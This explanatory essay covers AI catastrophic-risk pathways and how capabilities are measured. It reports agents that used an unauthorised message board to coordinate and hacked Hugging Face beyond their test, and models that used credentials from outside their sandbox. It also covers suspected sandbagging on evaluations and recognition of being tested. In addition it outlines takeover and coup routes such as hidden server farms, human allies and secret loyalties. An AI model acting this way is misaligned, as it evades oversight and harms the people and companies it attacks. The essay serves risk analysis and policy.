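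### A 32-step attack on a network

Hacking requires much less physical work than biology, so an AI can do more of it without help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test how much hacking an AI can do alone. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

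Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulation called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

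In long attacks, small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising a model's success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attempts it finishes, from 30% to 60%.

The same arithmetic makes defenders important. If a security team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, a model that otherwise finished 60% of its attempts would finish only about 12%. AISI's networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them, but that these tests don't show how it would do against good defences. The tests also limited how much computing the model could use, and AISI expects it would have done better with more.

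The attack doesn't require superhuman skill either, since a professional could do the same work in two or three working days. But AI increases the supply of attackers. Few people can spend 20 expert hours on every dentist's office in a country, but someone with enough computing power could attack all of them at once. AISI accordingly recommends ordinary precautions: installing security updates, restricting access, and keeping thorough logs.

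### An attack nobody ordered

In AISI's simulations, people told the model to attack, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

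To do real harm, the agents needed only to be good at hacking and at working together, not better than humans at everything. The incident also suggests that loss of control can happen without AGI, at least for days, although Transformer concedes that loss of control, unlike misuse, depends on AGI. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

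The incident was not a small takeover, because breaking into a company is much easier than ruling anything. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. They didn't need to win over a population, keep their own power supply running or hold on to what they had taken while governments tried to take it back. They apparently never tried to do these things, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have.

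The safeguards here have to contain the agents. A developer that tests hacking skills needs a test environment the agents can't hack their way out of, and people or programs that watch the agents while they run. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests wouldn't have helped, because the agents weren't acting on a criminal's request.

### Takeover by numbers

An AI might take over by being a better strategist than the best human organisations. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

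His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and that one copy uses 10^14 operations a second. Once training is over, the same amount of computation could run copies for:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

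Karnofsky expects such a population of AI copies to wait for an opportunity. Companies would deploy AI across the economy because it was profitable, and the copies would mostly behave well. Some would recruit human allies to buy property where they could run servers out of reach, or would hide what they were doing on a company's machines. From there they could develop weapons or break into other people's equipment. By the time an attack was obvious, switching off the known servers might not stop it.

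A system that scored 0.8 on all five tasks in the opening example, where 1 is the level of the best human, would meet none of the official's four rules, so he would release it without extra safeguards. Karnofsky's argument implies that the official shouldn't, because the rules apply to a single copy and the danger comes from hundreds of millions of copies. Karnofsky does assume broad abilities, since each copy can do more or less anything a person can do from a computer. His argument relies most on research, planning, making money, hacking and persuading people to help.

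The estimate of 300 million copies is uncertain. If running each copy took a hundred times as much computing power as he assumed, there would be only three million. But each might also work faster than a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at a hundred times human speed would do as much thinking as 300 million people. They couldn't carry out all their plans a hundred times as fast, because a human ally would still take a week to buy a warehouse. Amodei notes the same limit.

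It is also unclear what so many workers would do. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose writer claims no special expertise, objects that people may not know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers, or have much use for them outside certain industries. The writer still finds takeover plausible and doubts that Karnofsky's conclusion depends on such large numbers. That seems right, since a few million capable agents with a common plan would outnumber most armies. But with fewer agents, the case depends more on how well they could work together.

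Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would turn against people and mostly assumes that they could coordinate to overthrow humanity. In a footnote, he suggests that they could email one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did find a way to communicate, so the practical obstacle looks smaller than it did in 2022. But hundreds of agents cooperating on a task for a few days is much less demanding than hundreds of millions keeping a secret for years. If copies of the same model share a goal, they may be able to trust one another more than human conspirators can, but they also share weaknesses, which helps their developer.

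The argument is harder to make for AI systems from different companies. People often object that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, each will keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AI systems have more in common with one another than with their owners, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI relative to that of humans. He is right if they do have more in common, but models trained by rival companies for different purposes might have incompatible goals, and one might report another's plot in exchange for something that furthers its own.

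Some people who are more worried than Karnofsky also dispute the assumption of a human-level stage. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, predicts that weak AI systems will have uneven abilities and that strong ones will be far outside the human range. On that view, hundreds of millions of AI systems with roughly the abilities of a good office worker may never exist. A comment under *The Problem* points out that if they did exist for several years, the stronger systems would arrive in a world full of human-level AI, which people could use to strengthen their defences or study the stronger systems. Karnofsky would presumably question whether that human-level AI would be on people's side.

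To guard against a takeover by many AI copies, governments would need to know who controls large amounts of computing power, and developers would need to check whether agents pass messages they shouldn't. Running fewer copies may not be enough. Karnofsky worries that if cautious people ran very few, the idle computers would let a single escaped system multiply quickly.

### People who use AI to seize power

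Coup plotters have always needed other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally controlled the army, the police and the secret service, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this protection. They describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power.

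Heads of government or military commanders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The AI would have to do those people's jobs, such as watching crowds, flying drones, processing arrests and running the payroll, and it would need machines for the physical work. It wouldn't have to outperform the best humans, because these leaders would only need it to be competent and never refuse an order.

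The people who build AI could instead give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test, serve the army normally for years and then obey their manufacturer's chief executive on the day of the coup. Such a system needs to do its ordinary job well enough for the army to buy it, hide its loyalty and recognise when to act on it. The person who built in the loyalty could do most of the planning.

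The third method does require superhuman AI. Senior people in a government or an AI company could keep exclusive access to a system that surpasses everyone at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power step by step until they can stage a coup. These abilities are close to those listed in the argument that only power-relevant abilities matter. The main difference from a takeover by a rogue AI is that humans supply the ambition and start with official positions, money and legal authority, which a rogue AI would have to acquire.

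A coup is harder to carry out when it needs many people, because any of them might refuse and raise the alarm. If it needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. The figures are only illustrative, since real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, but they show how AI can make a coup much easier without replacing everyone. Gaps in the AI's abilities still give some protection, because the plotters have to trust another person with each job it can't do.

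A plotter also has to trust the AI. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for AI with its own goals to take power instead, because the plotter gives it the means and can't easily use other people to control it. A human coup could therefore become an AI takeover without the AI having to overcome any of the earlier obstacles itself. The AI would mainly need to seem loyal until the plotter had dismissed everyone who could stop it.

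Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies make and enforce rules against such misuse, look for secret loyalties in their systems, and share their best models with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries.

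Some of this advice conflicts with the safeguards against misuse. A developer should let as few people as possible use its most capable biology model to prevent a bioweapon, but it shouldn't be the only one with access to the most capable model for strategy, because that could enable a coup. A company could partly avoid the conflict by separating the abilities, so that courts, legislators and opposition parties could use its planning and analysis tools without getting help with viruses. If one general model has both abilities, the company would need effective filters to block help with viruses.

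### Losing influence without a fight

Humans could also lose most of their power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, roughly 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and people who depended on wages would have less to spend. Companies would then have less reason to produce what those people want.

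Governments would change in a similar way. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them content, and it needs them as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to countries that depend on oil, whose rulers can often ignore the public. People might also get most of their stories, news and even friendship from AI, and have less say over which ideas spread through their culture.

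These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI could pay for lobbying and advertising that makes people and governments accept more of it. Voters might ask the state to support people who had lost their jobs, but they would then depend on a state that needed them less and less. Firms and countries that held back on AI would risk losing to those that didn't. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

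This process depends heavily on how many kinds of work AI can do. Skill at seizing power is irrelevant, because nobody has to seize it. If AI could do office work but not nursing, building or teaching, tens of millions of people would still earn wages and could go on strike. System A, with its superhuman hacking and planning, would displace far fewer workers than a system that was adequate at most jobs.

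The comparison group also changes to the workers an AI would replace, who may be quite average. The AI has to be good enough for the customer at a lower price. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already use AI widely for stories, songs and pictures, although it can't always match the best humans, because it is cheap and can tailor its work to each person. An AI that wrote novels at 0.6 of the best novelist's level might gain little help from that ability in a coup, but it could take most of the market for paperback thrillers. So this harm requires more kinds of ability than a takeover does, but a lower level of each.

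Partial automation might even raise wages for a while. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it takes over the last. Workers in that model would get little warning from their pay. How long wages keep rising depends on how hard the last tasks are to automate, which is another reason gaps in AI's abilities matter.

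Two cases suggest that rights can survive after the economic reason for them weakens. Pensioners do very little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them rather well. They vote, and they own a lot of property. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and remained a democracy, probably because it was a stable one before it found the oil. But pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and hospitals, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

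*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is a weakness if the changes AI brings do serious damage along the way. Chip factories need stable suppliers and AI companies need customers who can pay, so a deep slump or a political revolt could stop the process while humans still had most of their influence. But an interruption might only delay the process. Kulveit and colleagues would also answer that people may not revolt if they are growing richer.

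Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring humans to oversee critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and human work. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind. They also want quicker and stronger democratic institutions, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. These measures would do little about laboratory accidents or stolen passwords, which need different remedies from job displacement.

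The table sets the harms against the abilities they need. "Gaps" means weaknesses in the AI's other abilities, such as poor novel-writing.

| Harm | What the AI has to do well | Must it be superhuman? | Do gaps protect people? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack by a person | Biology, and teaching it if the user is a beginner | No | Hardly, if the user can fill them | Filters, limited access, screening of DNA orders |
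| Cyberattack by a person | Hacking over many steps | No | Hardly | Security updates, active defenders, limited access |
| Attack by agents during a test or task | Hacking, some teamwork | No | Hardly | Strong isolation, live monitoring |
| Takeover by superior strategy | Strategy, persuasion, hacking, research | Yes, compared with the best groups | Only if the plan needs the missing ability and the AI can't get it elsewhere | Limits on what the AI can reach, checks on its goals |
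| Takeover by numbers | Most work at a computer, coordination | Not each copy | Partly, if the copies share them | Tracking of computing power, checks for collusion |
| Coup by people with AI | The jobs of soldiers and officials, or strategy and weapons design | Only for some routes | Yes, wherever plotters still need people | Audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers, shared access |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most paid work, at a lower price | No | Yes, while many people do the work AI can't | Taxes on AI revenue, human oversight, stronger democratic institutions |

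## What to measure, and what forecasts then mean

An official who fears an AI-assisted epidemic needs to know how good a model is at biology, while one who fears that people will gradually lose their influence needs to know how many kinds of work AI can do. Existing measurements divide the same way. Some test a single ability, and a company promises extra safeguards if a model reaches a set level, while others combine many tasks into one number.

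### One number from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is probably the best-known broad measure. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average wouldn't work, because models take different sets of benchmarks and some benchmarks are much easier than others. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and Epoch AI borrowed their solution, which is called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

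expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

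Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, a score of 167, so the last row shows what the formula predicts for it. At 99%, ARC-AGI can hardly distinguish it from a much better model. Epoch AI therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, and it includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%.

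GPT-4, released in March 2023, has about 126 points. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied. It is part of a series of detailed commentaries on system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

Epoch AI's scale uses two AI models to fix its units and has no human reference point, so we can't tell from a score of 167 whether a model beats the median adult, the best expert or a large company. *A Definition of AGI* and METR's time horizon both compare AI with people, which makes their results easier to interpret. But because Epoch AI doesn't need human scores, it can use benchmarks that nobody has given to a proper human sample.

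The choice of benchmarks also matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI's abilities, sorts them into five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None covers persuading people or beating an opponent. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, so someone worried about software can at least look at the software index alone.

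### A score out of 100 for human-level breadth

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, scores AI models in ten domains, each worth 10 points. The domains are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. A model that matched a highly proficient, well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

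| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is one point lower than the figure Fourati used. The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores for only these two models. Anyone could score a newer model by hand, though, because the definition describes tasks rather than giving a fixed set of questions.

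Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one of many possibilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory and still get nine points towards general intelligence. The weights are even less suitable for someone worried about AI gaining power. Reasoning, which includes planning as one of its five abilities, counts for only as much as hearing, which includes keeping a beat. Hacking has no domain of its own because the score deliberately leaves out specialised economic skills.

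The scale also stops at the human level. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10 points. The score is a reasonable way to find out what a system still lacks compared with an educated adult, which is what its designers wanted, but it can't show how far the system surpasses one.

Some of the gaps may matter less in practice than you would expect from the score. Developers compensate for the missing long-term memory by giving models very long documents to read at the start of each task, and they reduce made-up answers by letting models search the web. Hendrycks and his colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. But for a short task, such as breaking into a server in one night, an AI can manage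 with a file of notes instead of long-term memory.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers set a capability threshold for a single ability and promise to add safeguards before going further if a model passes it. Companies list few such abilities because they start from the worst harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

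The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists, as reflected in their 2026 reports, with Google DeepMind's framework as it stood in September 2025.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | CB-1 and CB-2 | Yes, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Hacking | High and Critical levels | Tests and safeguards, reported separately from its main risk thresholds | Yes |
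| AI research | High and Critical levels for "AI self-improvement" | A threshold for automated research, which it revised in August 2026 | Levels for speeding up research and for automating it |
| Persuasion | No tracked category | No threshold | A level for "harmful manipulation" |
| Escaping or undermining human control | Part of its analysis of self-improvement | A separate analysis of misaligned AI | Levels for reasoning that could defeat oversight |
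| Strategy over months or years | No | No | No |

The companies differ most over persuasion. OpenAI dropped it from its framework in 2025, preferring to handle it through rules on how people may use its products. Such rules can forbid a campaign manager to run a disinformation operation, but they don't help much if the model, without being asked, talks a technician into something. Google DeepMind has a level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

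All three cover AI research, but they measure different things. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level requires fully automated research, and one sign of that would be a "superhuman" research scientist. This is a narrow use of the word, since the system wouldn't have to beat humans at anything else.

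### What the latest designations mean

OpenAI's hacking ratings for its models rose quickly in 2026. In July it treated the GPT-5.6 models as High for hacking and biology, and none of them reached High for self-improvement, according to their system card. In September GPT-6 Astra became its first model rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists two newer models, Astra and the lighter Sol, as Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. The new Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at High for self-improvement.

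In one internal test, OpenAI tested the models on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model could break into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. "Critical" is a judgement about danger and doesn't require a model to beat the best human hackers.

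A model can also be rated Critical without being good at a wide range of tasks. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 that OpenAI specialised for security work, has that rating too. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that it completed 95% of its tasks against common business software and beat GPT-6 Astra at finding flaws in programs whose source code it couldn't see. An official who waited for a broad index to rise before restricting it could wait a long time.

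Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model has passed CB-1 but not CB-2, though with some uncertainty. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November.

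The evidence on Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgement goes into such a decision. Teams of experts used the model to write research plans within 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed it.

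Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion that its use of Mythos 5.2 doesn't speed up its overall progress enough to pass the AI research threshold. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a later internal model, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic. But Mowshowitz argues that the two models are close enough in ability that Anthropic can't be confident in its conclusion. If he is right, the threshold is weak because the company that has to act on the result also interprets it.

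### Measuring by human working time

METR's time horizon is between a broad index and a test of one ability. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model, fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the rate is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study, notes that this is a kind of item response theory too. Because METR measures difficulty in human time, its result means something to a person who has never heard of the benchmarks. The ECI's result is less clear because the index combines many more benchmarks.

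*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that capability had risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's horizon has grown exponentially. This difference is mostly one of units. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and METR's horizon went from about 3.5 minutes to about 214. That is nearly six doublings, or about one for every four ECI points. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the horizon also rises in nearly a straight line, so neither graph alone can show whether AI progress itself is steady or explosive.

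METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, AI research and cybersecurity. They are clearly specified, and a computer can usually score them. The AI normally has no opponent and doesn't have to gain anyone's trust. A horizon of 16 hours therefore means that a model can do half of the tasks of this kind that take a professional 16 hours, not half of everything a professional does in two days.

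The 50% standard is also generous. On METR's typical curve, a model reaches 99% success only on tasks about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. These figures exaggerate the problem if the model always succeeds at some long tasks and always fails at others, because an AI that knew which were which could choose a plan that included only tasks it can do.

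The 16-hour ceiling on METR's measurements comes from a shortage of long tasks. Suppose METR had 30 tasks that take people 16 hours each. A model with a true horizon of 32 hours would complete about 19 of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 23. Luck could easily change either result by two or three tasks, so METR would struggle to tell the models apart. In May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay experts for weeks of work to time each one.

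### Strategy, allies and resources

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that long-range planning, coalition-building and gathering resources matter most. These abilities are among the hardest to measure, particularly when people are trying to stop the AI, though a few evaluations attempt to measure parts of them.

The board game Diplomacy tests coalition-building. Seven players, each commanding a European power, negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. It more than doubled their average score and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Its language model was tiny by current standards and couldn't have written a good novel. So a system can be good at winning allies in a limited setting while being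 poor at most other things. But the players had five minutes a turn, started with roughly equal forces, and had no outside authority, such as the police, to call on.

Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, tests whether an AI can gather resources over a long period. In its second version, an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiate with them, set its own prices and deal with complaints. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make about $63,000. Newer models have probably done better, but the simulated year takes only hours of real time, and dishonest suppliers are much weaker opponents than governments.

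A strategist also has to learn from its own failures. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI can get better at a complex board game by playing it. Models struggled, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is some evidence that the lack of long-term memory shown in the AGI score handicaps models at strategy, although the result is several months old and comes from a single game.

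Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a broader scale with ten axes, including planning, memory, coordination with others and economic output. It combines them with a geometric mean, which penalises systems with uneven scores. It would also test whether a system can maintain and expand itself without help. So far he has tried it only on made-up data.

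None of these tests pits an AI against capable human organisations for months. One reason is that AI changes too quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 in the second half of 2026, so by the end of a six-month test of GPT-5.6, the company would have replaced it twice. Another reason is that such tests are hard to make realistic. To test whether an AI can recruit people against their employer's wishes, researchers would have to let it manipulate real employees, or hire volunteers who know that nothing important is at stake.

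A third obstacle is that a good strategist may know when someone is testing it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic had put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may behave better, or it may have suspected a test. Anthropic says such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

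The same doubt affects tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. He has no proof, and the results could also differ because the groups used different tests. But if models sometimes hold back, a high score for strategy is good evidence of a model's ability to plan, though a low score may understate it.

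### Hidden peaks and missing items

Broad measures and thresholds fail in different ways. A broad measure can hide a dangerously high result among ordinary ones, as the average did for the imaginary System A once its list included enough arts.

The ECI has the same weakness. Suppose a model scores 50% on 40 benchmarks and 99% on one that tests hacking, and that all 41 have the same difficulty and a slope of 0.1. The hacking score alone would place the model 46 points above its level on the other 40, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the index fits a single capability to all 41 scores, so the extra hacking skill would raise the model's rating by only about one point, a change that is easy to mistake for noise.

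Something similar happened with GPT-6.2. Astra and Sol scored very close to each other on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, according to Mowshowitz, but only Astra passed the High threshold for self-improvement. Anyone who saw only the index would have thought the two needed much the same precautions.

Threshold lists fail when a dangerous ability isn't on them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders, but that would not by itself trigger anything in OpenAI's framework, because persuasion isn't a tracked category. None of the three companies has a threshold for teamwork among agents, even though about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

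Even a complete list of abilities can fail if each one is tested separately. Suppose a company holds back any model that gets into a simulated bank in more than 30% of attempts, either by hacking or by deceiving the staff, with each method tested separately. A model that succeeds 25% of the time with each method passes both tests. If it can try one method after the other and the two are independent, it gets in 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, of the time. Testers would find this out only if they let the model choose its own way in.

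The two kinds of measurement are more useful together. An official can use a broad index such as the ECI to decide when a new model is different enough to need fresh testing, including tests of abilities missing from a list written in 2025. The specific thresholds on such a list can then settle which safeguards the model needs. Each measure would be a poor basis for the other decision.

### Dates for different machines

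On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes both men. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but in this dispute he used ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. A forecast of "AGI" could therefore have already come true as Huang uses the term, but be decades from coming true as someone else uses it.

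Definitions that sound similar can describe quite different machines. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the *Levels of AGI* scale sets "competent" at the median skilled person and "expert" at the 90th percentile. Even the 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* placed AI only at the level below competent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116.

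The definitions don't easily explain the 69-year gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap either, because both questions were about what would be possible. The wording around the questions is probably the cause. Researchers who got the second question had already thought about particular jobs, including some that would be hard to automate, and only the first question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, a change of wording can move a date from this survey by more than half a century.

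The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts more recently, in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.5 × 0.8), so the unconditional median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, would be later than 2050. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

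The AI Futures Project forecasts a much narrower system, an "automated coder" that could take over all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. Most of its published dates have been within a few years of 2030. An automated coder wouldn't need to be any good at law, accounting or teaching, so someone could expect one 20 years before AGI without contradicting the panel.

How much of those 20 years comes from the definitions depends on the forecaster. The AI Futures Project expects automated coders to speed up AI research, so in its model a system that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task tends to follow them within a few years. Someone who thinks AI must learn each profession from that profession's own data and experience would expect a much longer wait. The invented dates below show how this affects the comparison.

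| Forecaster | Automated coder | AI that beats most experts in every desk job |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI research to feed on itself | 2030 | 2033 |
| Expects slow progress in each profession | 2034 | 2050 |

The first forecaster's date for the coder, 2030, is 20 years before the second's date for the broader system, 2050. The change of definition accounts for three of those years if we use the first forecaster's dates for both systems, and 16 if we use the second's, so the share due to definitions depends on which forecaster we ask. We can only learn how much the definitions matter by asking the same people about both systems, with the same wording and assumptions. If each person gives similar dates for the two systems, most of the public disagreement is about how AI will develop, especially whether its abilities will improve together.

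None of these forecasts gives a date for a system that beats the best human organisations at strategy. The coder forecast is closest to an ability that gains power, since it concerns AI research, but it covers only the programming. Some of the relevant dates for hacking have already passed. OpenAI's first Critical rating for hacking, for example, came in September 2026. A government that planned its cyber defences around 2050 because experts gave that date for AGI would be using a forecast about work such as accounting and law.
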